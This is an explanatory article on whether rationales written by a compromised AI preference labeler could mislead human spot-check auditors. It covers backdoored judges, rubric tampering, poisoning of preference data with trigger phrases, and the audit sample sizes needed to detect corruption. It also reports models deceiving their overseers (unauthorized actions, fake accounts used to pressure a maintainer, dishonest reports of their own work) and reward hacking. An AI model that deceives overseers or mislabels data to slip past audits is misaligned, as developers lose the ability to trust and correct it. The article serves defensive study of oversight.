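# Can a compromised AI labeler's rationales mislead human auditors?

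## How AI labelers, rationales and human spot-checks fit together

Developers train chatbots and other language models partly on comparisons. A model produces two answers to the same request, a judge picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. People made nearly all of these decisions at first, but other AI models now make a large share of them, often with written reasons, and people check a sample. This arrangement works only if those people can still recognise a bad decision when it comes with a well-written defence.

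An AI labeler is a model that decides which of two answers is better, so that its choices can be used to train another model. Each decision is a preference label, and the reasons the labeler writes for it are its rationale. An auditor is a person who spot-checks the labels by reviewing a sample of them. A compromised labeler systematically gives wrong labels on some inputs, either because somebody tampered with it or because it has aims its developers did not intend.

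### From a pair of answers to a trained model

A labeler might compare two answers to a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The first says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the second is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere. The label records that the first answer won. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative on offer. The label can be sound even if both answers are wrong, so a mistake in the chosen answer is not enough for an auditor to conclude that the label is wrong.

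Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps in its classic form. People label pairs; the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single numerical score; and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model learns from the labels through a formula that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, derives in full. If d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the probability that the chosen answer wins is

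P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training adjusts the scores to make P as large as possible over all the labels. Suppose the reward model already scores the better of two answers two points higher. P is then 0.88 for a correct label and 0.12 for a flipped one. The strength of the correction is proportional to 1 − P, so the flipped label produces a correction about seven times as strong as the correct label would. The formula treats a wrong label the same way as a correct label on a pair that the reward model had misjudged.

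Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, merges the last two steps of RLHF. It raises the language model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of that model. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows that the same weighting carries over, and the update is largest where the model's current ranking disagrees most with the label.

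In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does the labeling and the rest of the process stays the same. The name comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compared pairs of answers against written principles. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says RLAIF became the default after some early argument over whether it worked. Cost was one obvious reason. He estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI preference less than one cent, so 100,000 AI labels would cost under $1,000. If checking a label costs about as much as making one by hand, having humans check 1% of those labels would cost $1,000 to $10,000 or more. That is more than the cost of all the AI labels, which would help explain why audits stay small.

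Leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. A compromised labeler's mistakes would all lean the same way, so they would not cancel over thousands of pairs as random mistakes tend to.

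### Why labelers write rationales

Early AI labelers gave no reasons. The developer showed the model two answers marked A and B and checked which letter the model rated as the more probable next word. Current labelers usually write an assessment before giving a verdict. Developers want this because a language model produces text piece by piece, so the verdict can draw on the assessment, and because a person can read the assessment later.

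The labelers used to train NVIDIA's recent open models follow the usual format. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the labeler discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a labeler of the same design that compares every pair of answers the model in training gives to a prompt. Sixteen answers to one prompt would mean 120 comparisons, too many for people to read them all. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the shopping company Shopee's labeler writes a rubric and an evaluation before choosing A, B or a tie.

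Developers mostly reward these labelers for their verdicts. NVIDIA's training reward for the *Nemotron 3 Nano* labeler compared its ranking and scores with the reference ones and checked the format of the output, but did not measure the quality of the reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes from recent work that correct labels can come with unreliable rationales, which is unsurprising given such rewards. Faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale states what actually produced the label, is separate from the quality of the reasoning.

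Several groups have started to train labelers' reasoning as well as their verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns critiques written by people into general criteria and rewards the labeler for meeting them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared two labelers built on the same model, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for both its verdicts and its rationales. A language model trained with the second labeler did better on both parts of a standard test, by 7% on creative writing. The paper's explanation is that creative prompts carry implicit constraints, such as strict word limits, and a labeler rewarded only for verdicts is easier to game on those.

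Evidence is mixed on whether writing a rationale improves an AI labeler's labels, although the literature tends to suggest that it does. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says that explicit rationales improve both accuracy and transparency, but it says so in a survey of earlier work. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measured the effect on models trained with the labels, using small models of four billion parameters and Elo ratings, a scale of relative strength borrowed from chess. Labelers with no special training produced a stronger model when they reasoned first, but labelers trained for the job produced a stronger one when they gave only an answer. That model's rating peaked at 961, against 803 with reasoning. If this result holds for larger models, some developers will have a performance reason to drop rationales, which would leave their auditors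 with only the labels.

### A case where the rationales gave the error away

The best-documented example of rationales helping people find bad labels involves UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback. *UltraFeedback*, the paper that introduced it, reports more than a million pieces of feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4 on 250,000 conversations. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that the dataset is still widely used. GPT-4 rated each answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also wrote a critique with an overall score. The developers of Zephyr, a well-known open model, used the overall scores to decide which answer in each pair counted as chosen.

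In late 2023 the data company Argilla was preparing its own model, Notus, from the same data. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score, highest first, and saw that many of the top answers were poor. They then compared the scores with the written critiques and found highly negative critiques beside scores of 10, the maximum. A quick search turned up hundreds of such cases, and Argilla later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* gives the same account and adds that the company reported the bug to the dataset's maintainers and told the Zephyr team, who ran an extra experiment to validate Argilla's fix.

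The fix was to ignore the overall score and average the four ratings. That changed the chosen answer in about half of all pairs, though most of those changes must come from the different measure, not the bug. The effect on the trained model was small. Notus differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. It scored 91.42 against Zephyr's 90.60 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, and 7.30 against 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Even large changes to preference labels may barely change scores on general benchmarks.

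Anyone who saw the critique and the number side by side could spot the error, because the critique was right and the number contradicted it. An auditor could not count on such a contradiction from a compromised labeler, because the labeler could write its rationale to fit its label.

### What an auditor sees

Suppose a developer wants a model that summarises long documents, and the developer's instructions put accuracy ahead of style. One document is a town library's thirty-page annual report, which gives 14 March as the opening date of a new reading room. Summary A gives the right date in two long, clumsy sentences. Summary B is brisk and well organised but gives the date as 14 May. The labeler prefers B. Its rationale is that B is clearer, puts the main news first and would suit a busy reader.

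Everything in that rationale is true. The auditor sees the request, the two summaries, the label and the rationale on screen, probably with a link to the report. Reading all of this except the report takes perhaps a minute, and the auditor may well then agree that B is the clearer summary. To reject the label, the auditor has to notice that the dates differ, open the report, find the passage and remember that accuracy comes first. The auditor also has to check the facts in A, because preferring B would be correct if A contained two worse errors.

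The auditor would face the same search without the rationale, but the rationale offers a judgment about clarity before the auditor has asked about dates.

Some developers ask their labelers for evidence as well as reasons. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used an AI judge to classify 21,708 model responses, and required each classification to include a rationale and verbatim quotes from the response. A program can catch invented quotes by checking them against the response. This check would not have helped with the library report, because a quote containing Summary B's wrong date would still pass. The mistake shows only when somebody compares the summary with the report.

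### Three conditions for harm

For a compromised labeler's rationales to do damage through this process, three things have to be true:

1. The labeler gives wrong labels on some inputs.
2. Its rationales make auditors accept those labels more often than they otherwise would.
3. Enough wrong labels get through to change the model that trains on them.

Testing whether rationales mislead auditors requires comparing two rates with and without rationales. The catch rate is the share of wrong labels in the sample that auditors reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound labels that they reject. Suppose a sample of 100 labels contains 10 wrong ones. Without rationales, auditors reject 6 of the 10 wrong labels and 9 of the 90 sound ones, for 13 errors in all. With rationales, they reject 4 of the wrong labels and 3 of the sound ones, for 9 errors. These figures are invented, but auditors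 could well become more accurate overall while their catch rate falls, as it does here from 60% to 40%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that rationales had improved the audit.

Auditors persuaded by a misleading rationale could also distort later checks. *AURA* (2026) proposes a way to allocate limited human review. It estimates how likely each AI label is to match a human's and updates the estimate as human verdicts come in, treating those verdicts as the standard. If reviewers read a persuasive rationale before deciding, they could record a wrong label as verified, which would make similar labels look more reliable than they are.

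The effect on the trained model is hard to predict from the number of wrong labels. Which labels are wrong, and whether the errors form a pattern that training can exploit, probably matters more. The Notus comparison might suggest that a good deal of relabeling has little effect on a model, but *R-Align* (2026) found very different results with two AI labelers that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. It used each labeler to train the same kind of model. Measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but with one of the labelers the trained model's performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without the model doing the task better.

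As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested all three conditions together. *DramaGrow* (2026) comes close to testing the second. Five reviewers rated AI judges' rationales on 32 pairs of drama scripts for how reasonable they were and how well the evidence supported them, before seeing the human annotators' reasons. But the human annotators had disagreed among themselves on all 32 pairs, so there was no agreed right answer, and the ratings cannot show whether a highly rated rationale ever accompanied a wrong label. The AI judges also had not been compromised.

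The security literature has the same gap. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on AI judges and selected 45. They sorted these into attacks on judges, attacks that use judges, defences built on judges, evaluations of judges and uses of judges in security work. None of the five categories is about people reading a judge's rationales. The review favoured highly ranked journals and conferences and included only a few preprints, so it could have missed a recent experiment. A direct test would need a labeler whose wrong labels are known, two groups of auditors who see the same labels with or without its rationales, and a model trained on the labels each group approves.

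## How corrupted labels enter training, and what a spot-check can detect

Someone can tamper with a labeler by altering its training data or its rubric, the written criteria it judges by. Researchers have done both in controlled experiments. A labeler might also mislabel because of its own unintended aims, but the evidence for this is thinner and comes from models doing other kinds of work. The cause matters less to an auditor than how many labels are wrong and where they are in the dataset, because these largely determine whether a sample of practical size will reveal the problem.

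### Tampered training data

Many developers train their labelers on examples of judging, so anyone who can alter those examples can alter the labeler. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5 and was built on Mistral 7B, an open model. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. Here the rule was to give the top score, and the trigger was a rare word. When tampered examples made up 1% of the judge's training data, its average score for answers containing the trigger rose from 1.4 to 4.6.

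The attacker in that result had complete control over which examples to alter and how. Tong and colleagues also simulated weaker attackers who tampered with 10% of the data. An attacker working as an annotator, who could write inputs and labels but not choose which ones the developer used, raised the average score from 1.35 to 2.96. An attacker who could only plant text on websites and hope that a developer collected it raised the score from 1.31 to 2.33. A judge that compared two answers, as preference labeling requires, was harder to corrupt. An attacker with full control raised the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the attacker's model from 22.5% to 95%, but the annotator's attack gained nothing.

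A routine check might well have exposed the judge that compared answers, because its agreement with a reference model, GPT-4o-mini, fell from about 79% to 54% on ordinary inputs. The paper calls this a slight drop, but 25 points is a lot even on a test of 80 prompts. The judge that gave scores was much harder to spot, since its agreement on ordinary inputs rose from 42.5% to 45%. Averaging the weights of two tampered judges was an effective repair, bringing the inflated score down from 4.9 to 1.6. None of these results cover the rationales a tampered judge would write for its scores and choices.

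### An altered rubric

Changing a rubric requires no access to the model or its training data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for rubric wordings that kept an AI judge's agreement with human labels steady on a benchmark but lowered it on a second set of prompts. In the worst cases, agreement on the second set fell from 61.9% to 52.4% for helpfulness and from 82.6% to 54.7% for harmlessness. Benchmark agreement rose slightly in both cases, from 72.8% to 73.2% for helpfulness. A developer who accepted rubric edits based on the benchmark would have accepted both.

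Reading the rubric would probably not have helped either. In blind comparisons, both AI and human reviewers tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals. One altered rubric put more weight on brevity, which sounds reasonable. Using it, the judge chose a minimal answer to a technical question over a more complete one, and the model trained on such labels gave answers one token long, roughly one word.

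The rationale in a case like this could be entirely faithful. The labeler prefers the shorter answer, says so, and can cite the rubric in support. An auditor who checks the label against the same rubric has no reason to reject it, and could detect the problem only by knowing what the developer originally wanted.

This kind of drift can happen without an attacker. Random rewrites of the rubric lowered agreement on the same helpfulness prompts from 61.9% to 57.2%. The usual remedies did little against deliberate attacks. A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point fall in harmlessness. Ding and colleagues write that limited spot-checks would miss the drift, but they do not test this in their main experiments.

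### Misaligned aims

The 2026 disclosures of deceptive conduct by leading models show that such models can deceive the people who oversee their work, though none of the disclosures concerned labeling. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as "a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet". The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and, by the institute's October account, made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm.

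In its October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute more cautiously described "potentially deceptive behaviors" and, as the cybersecurity news site The Record reported, said that its own test design had enabled the incident to some degree. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Still, the maintainer was in a position like an auditor's, having to decide whether to accept a model's work while the model pushed for acceptance.

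The other, less dramatic disclosure concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 after internal tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. This case is perhaps closer to labeling than the first, because a rationale is also a model's account of its own work. Neither case shows whether a model would mislabel, or how often.

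### How many wrong labels change a model

To measure how much damage wrong labels do, researchers have corrupted a known share of preference pairs and trained a model on the result. In most of these poisoning experiments, they added a trigger phrase to some prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers on those prompts only. If the attack works, the trained model behaves normally until somebody uses the phrase.

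Early work used RLHF with a reward model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that the reward model was easy to corrupt. Flipping the preferred answer in 0.5% of pairs cut its accuracy on prompts with the trigger phrase from 75% to 44%. Changing the language model trained with that reward model took about ten times as many flipped pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used no trigger phrase and added new pairs whose answers praised or criticised a named company or group. The added pairs were hard to detect because their answers closely resembled the originals.

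Later studies examined DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labels. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) showed that some pairs matter far more than others. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a smaller test.

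| Study | Model trained | Corrupted share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 (7B and 13B), reward model | About 5% | Harmful answers when the trigger appears |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL, reward model | 1% or 4.6%, added | Wanted mentions doubled in most experiments after one round |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with trigger | Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.5%, chosen for influence | About as harmful as 4–5% chosen at random |
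| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | Mistral 7B, DPO | 25%, chosen for influence | About as harmful as 50% chosen at random |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, DPO | 1.5% or 2% | Harmful answers to 92.8% or 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, reward model | 5% | Almost no effect |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia and Qwen, DPO | 10% | Attack success rose, but to a limited level |
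| Ding and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Agreement with human labels down 9.5 or 7.1 points | Won 40.2% or 41.7% of comparisons with a model trained on labels from the original rubric |

Second-hand accounts of other 2024 work are consistent with this. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that tests with PoisonBench, a benchmark for these attacks, showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the attack's effect.

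The reward model seems to offer some protection, but a developer should not rely on it too heavily. Sanderson and colleagues found that corrupting an earlier stage of training had no effect on its own, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. Corrupting only the reward model's data also had no effect. In their larger models, corrupting both brought the backdoor back.

These doses do not apply directly to a compromised labeler. An AI labeler does not write the prompts, so it cannot plant a trigger phrase in them. It can only respond to something already in the data, such as a topic, a brand or a language. It does not write the answers either, which makes the *Best-of-Venom* figures a poor guide. The low-dose results therefore probably overstate what a labeler could do with the same number of labels. The 25% and 50% figures apply to harm that gives training no other pattern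 to pick up. A labeler biased on one subject would need a dose somewhere between those figures and the low doses.

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested a bias of that sort. They flipped the labels on between a quarter and all of the pairs that involved hate speech, and the reward models' overall accuracy fell by only about 1 to 7 points. The models were small and old, and their accuracy was only about 66% before the flips, but the result suggests that a developer who watches only overall accuracy could miss a subject on which every label is wrong.

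The rubric experiment is the closest match to this problem because an AI labeler produced all the labels. A net loss of 7 to 10 points in agreement was enough to make the trained model noticeably worse. Corrupted labels do not always have so much effect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, both models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in at least 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, but the attack had limited success on new prompts. All the models in these studies are small by current standards, and how the doses change with model size is an open question.

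### How large a sample the auditors need

Suppose auditors check a random sample of n labels. Let p be the share of labels that are corrupted, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. The auditors should reject about pcn corrupted labels and (1 − p)fn sound ones. With no corruption they would reject about fn. Subtracting gives the extra rejections that corruption causes:

excess = p(c − f)n

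The number of false rejections also varies by chance from one sample to the next. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is about √(f(1 − f)n). If the developer wants the excess to be z times as large as this noise, the sample has to be

n = z²f(1 − f) / (p²(c − f)²)

As an illustration, suppose 1% of 100,000 labels are corrupted, auditors wrongly reject 10% of correct labels, and the detection threshold is z = 3, which keeps false alarms to roughly one audit in 700. If auditors catch 60% of the corrupted labels, the sample must contain about 32,400 labels. If they catch 35%, it must contain about 129,600, which is more than the whole dataset. Even checking all 100,000 would produce only 250 extra rejections against noise of about 95.

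Here, even a sample of 2,000 would produce 10 extra rejections at the higher catch rate and 5 at the lower one. The noise is about 13 rejections, so the developer would learn almost nothing from the audit about whether the labeler was compromised.

The corrupted share matters most, because halving it quadruples the sample. The same false rejection rate and z give these sizes:

| Corrupted share | Sample at a 60% catch rate | Sample at a 35% catch rate |
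|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 129,600 | 518,400 |
| 1% | 32,400 | 129,600 |
| 2% | 8,100 | 32,400 |
| 5% | 1,296 | 5,184 |
| 10% | 324 | 1,296 |
| 25% | 52 | 207 |

A small audit can therefore catch broad corruption, such as a labeler that flips a quarter of all labels, in an afternoon. Detecting the 2% dose that gave Sanderson and colleagues complete success would take thousands of checks. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human preference, 8,100 checks would cost at least $8,100, many times the price of the AI labels.

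The formula also qualifies the warning that spot-checks miss rubric drift, because which labels auditors check can matter more than how many. If the whole 27.9-point fall in harmlessness came from newly wrong labels, auditors with a 60% catch rate would need to check about 42 labels from the affected kind of prompt to detect it. If those prompts made up only 5% of the dataset, auditors sampling from the whole dataset would need to check about 16,600.

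The sample sizes this formula gives are somewhat optimistic. At those sizes, the expected excess just reaches the alarm level, so the audit would raise the alarm about half the time. Catching the problem nine times in ten would take roughly twice as many labels, or about 66,000 in the first example.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, that the developer knows f, and that nobody takes a second look at the rejections. The second assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. In the first example, corruption raises the overall rejection rate from 10% to 10.5%, and a new, slightly stricter auditor would have the same effect. The developer could estimate f by having the same auditors check labels known to be sound, but if this reference set were as large as the sample, each would need about 64,800 labels because both are noisy.

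Rationales could change both c and f. In the earlier example of 100 labels, rationales lowered the catch rate from 60% to 40% and the false rejection rate from 10% to 3.3%. With those rates, the required sample falls from 32,400 to about 21,600, because there is much less noise to hide the excess. A rationale that lowers only the catch rate does not reduce the required sample.

### Why a rejection is weak evidence on its own

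A false rejection rate of 10% may be optimistic. Choosing the better of two answers is often a matter of judgment, so a person can disagree with a reasonable label. With the original rubrics, the judges that Ding and colleagues tested matched the human labels on about 59% to 83% of pairs, depending on the judge and the dataset. In Rando and Tramèr's study, a clean reward model matched 73% of the labels in Anthropic's data, which they considered a very strong result for such a difficult task.

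These rates measure how often models agree with people, so some of the gap is model error. Anthropic's dataset cannot show how often two people agree, because only one annotator ranked each pair. Still, the figures give little reason to expect auditors to agree with 90% of sound labels when they simply choose the answer they prefer.

If auditors reject 30% of sound labels and still catch 60% of corrupted ones, the required sample in the 1% example rises from 32,400 to 210,000. Individual rejections are also weak evidence of corruption. About one rejected label in 18 would be corrupted at a false rejection rate of 10%, and about one in 50 at 30%. An auditor's instructions therefore matter a good deal. "Reject if the label is clearly wrong under the developer's criteria" should produce far fewer false rejections than "reject if you would have chosen the other answer".

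### What a second look changes

In adjudication, a second reviewer examines each rejected label more carefully, for instance by opening the source document and checking the disputed facts. This should remove most false rejections. Suppose the second reviewer upholds 90% of the correct rejections and 5% of the mistaken ones. The effective catch rate falls from 60% to 54%, but the effective false rejection rate falls from 10% to 0.5%. The required sample drops from 32,400 labels to about 1,600, of which about 160 need a second review. If the first-round catch rate is 35%, the required sample drops from 129,600 to about 4,700.

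These figures are again illustrative, and the formula is only rough when the counts are this small. Still, the improvement is large, and it comes from reviewing a few hundred disputed labels instead of tens of thousands of ordinary ones. The second reviewer has to be reliable, though, because one who upheld mistaken rejections as readily as correct ones would add work without adding information.

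Adjudication cannot recover a wrong label that the first auditor accepted, because nobody looks at that label again. The first-round catch rate therefore still limits the whole procedure, so it matters whether persuasive rationales lower it. If 1% of labels are corrupted, an audit of 2,000 would contain only about 20 of the 1,000 corrupted labels in the dataset, and correcting the ones it finds would leave nearly all of the rest in place. The audit is useful mainly because its findings can justify investigating the labeler.

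A confirmed error does not prove corruption, because honest labelers make mistakes too. The developer has to compare the number of confirmed errors with the labeler's normal error rate, or look for a pattern. Twelve unrelated mistakes in a sample of 2,000 would be unremarkable for most labelers, but it would be hard to explain by chance if all twelve favoured the same company.

### When no single label looks wrong

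Even perfect adjudication would miss some biased labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of numbers, and had a second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, supply preferences between the lists. When they trained the first model on those labels, its stated preference moved towards that animal, and training on the reversed labels moved it away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. The researchers calculated the labels from the second copy's internal probabilities, so their labeler differed from one that writes a rationale and a verdict.

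Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in a more common form of training, where a model learns from a judge's scores on its own answers. They detected it in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal pair and set-up. The changes were small, typically altering the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a modest reason not to use a labeler closely related to the trained model.

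Nobody can say which of two meaningless lists of numbers is better, so an auditor has no reason to reject the biased labels more often than any others. The catch rate then equals the false rejection rate, and no sample is large enough to reveal the bias. To find it, the developer would have to test the labeler or the trained model directly.

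## What rationales add when an AI label is wrong by accident

Either an AI labeler's choice or its rationale could lead an auditor to accept a wrong label. If the choice alone causes most of these errors, hiding the rationale would help a developer little, because the auditor would still defer to the choice. Several experiments have measured the two effects separately. The AI systems in them made ordinary mistakes and gave explanations that weren't meant to deceive, so the results are a baseline for judging how much more a compromised labeler could mislead auditors.

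### Separating the label from its reasons

The label effect is the change in people's decisions when they see the AI's answer, compared with seeing no AI output. The rationale effect is the further change when they also read the AI's reasons. Measuring both requires three groups doing the same task: one with no AI output, one with only the label, and one with the label and the rationale. Without the label-only group, an experiment can measure only the two effects combined.

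In a trial at Anthropic, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

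The arguments may have persuaded participants, or participants may have accepted the option because it was there and only used the arguments afterwards, when they needed something to say. The results fit both explanations because the trial compared two opposite options, each with arguments, and never tested a recommendation without them.

### What the label does on its own

The experiment closest to label checking is in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024). A language model labels texts and explains each label, a second model (the verifier) scores how trustworthy each label looks, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. To find out what those people should see, the researchers showed crowdworkers the text alone, the text with the AI's label, or the text with the label and its explanation.

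They used two tasks. In SNLI, a standard language test, people judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In stance detection, people identify the position a text takes on an issue. On SNLI, people were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. On stance detection, the three groups did not differ significantly.

The results are more useful when split by whether the AI was right, as Megagon Labs, the laboratory behind the study, does in its summary. When the AI was right, seeing its label made people more accurate, and adding its explanation made them more accurate still. When it was wrong, which is the case that matters most to an audit, seeing the label made people less accurate than seeing no AI output, and adding the explanation made no further difference.

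The explanations seem to have reduced the number of correct labels that people overturned without making them miss more wrong ones, which would benefit a developer. In the earlier example with 1% of labels corrupted, halving the false rejection rate from 10% to 5% while keeping the catch rate at 60% would cut the required sample from 32,400 labels to about 14,100. However, the study is weak evidence for relying on this benefit, because a crowdsourced experiment can easily miss a difference of a few points, and the explanations came from models available by early 2024, which wrote less fluently than current ones.

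A second experiment separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation in the same people. In *The Persuasion Paradox* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 master's students puzzles from the RAVEN set. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with one panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. The students answered each puzzle unaided, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the AI's answer. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) used a similar sequence with people checking claims about non-disclosure agreements.

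Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer, but the explanation that followed mainly raised their confidence. Accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation, while confidence on a five-point scale, which had hardly moved when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61), rose to 3.81. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. With only 27 students, this is weak evidence that explanations don't affect accuracy, and people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to revise it.

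In the same data, among students whose first answer differed from the AI's, 81.8% of the least confident switched to the AI's answer, compared with 35.9% of the most confident. An auditor working outside their own field will often have low confidence too.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found a similar effect in tasks with no single correct answer, such as many preference labeling tasks. They collected 7,000 annotations from 350 people and found that AI suggestions shifted the distribution of people's labels and made them more confident. If auditors behave the same way, a low rejection rate is weaker evidence of label quality than it seems, since some of the agreement comes from having seen the label first.

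One possible reason is that auditors count the same evidence twice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) reports on a mathematical model from MIT in which AI advice lowers accuracy when people do not realise that it repeats information they already have. In the library example, the auditor notices that Summary B reads better, then sees that the labeler chose B and treats this as a second opinion. If the labeler was responding to the same smooth prose, the auditor becomes more certain without having learned anything new.

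### More agreement, no better decisions

Larger experiments do find that rationales have an effect, mostly on how often people follow the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Each saw a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a set income. Everyone also saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right on roughly 67% to 76% of items. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the rest read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

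The researchers preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance did, but it did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, by about 0.45 of a standard deviation, as calculated from the published test statistic. The increase with the mildly persuasive style was close to significant, and the extremely persuasive style did not raise reliance any further, perhaps because its exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off. Auditors who look out for overt persuasion would therefore be guarding against the least effective style in this study.

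Reliance can rise without accuracy rising because some of the extra agreement goes to wrong answers. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its correct predictions that people follow, and w the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. With two options to choose from,

human accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If explanations raise reliance on correct predictions (r) and on wrong ones (w) by the same amount, accuracy changes by (2a − 1) times that amount. With an AI that is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), raising both by five points would raise accuracy by only two points, probably too little for this experiment to detect. For accuracy to stay level, w would have to rise 2.3 times as much as r.

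Marusich and colleagues compared reliance on wrong and correct predictions and found that reliance on wrong ones grew at least as much, and in some groups more. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result justifies another experiment but is not yet strong enough to base an audit on. A smaller share of people beat the AI's own accuracy with the two persuasive styles (22.5% and 23.8%) than with a neutral explanation or none (31.2% and 30.0%), but that difference was not significant.

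In an audit where 99% of labels are sound, relying five points more on all labels, sound or wrong, would raise overall accuracy by 4.9 points even though the catch rate would fall by five points. Participants in this experiment also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice that the AI was fallible. Auditors seldom get this feedback, and they see far fewer errors.

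The best evidence from real work is a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a health equity challenge, and GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 of these decisions and found that screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

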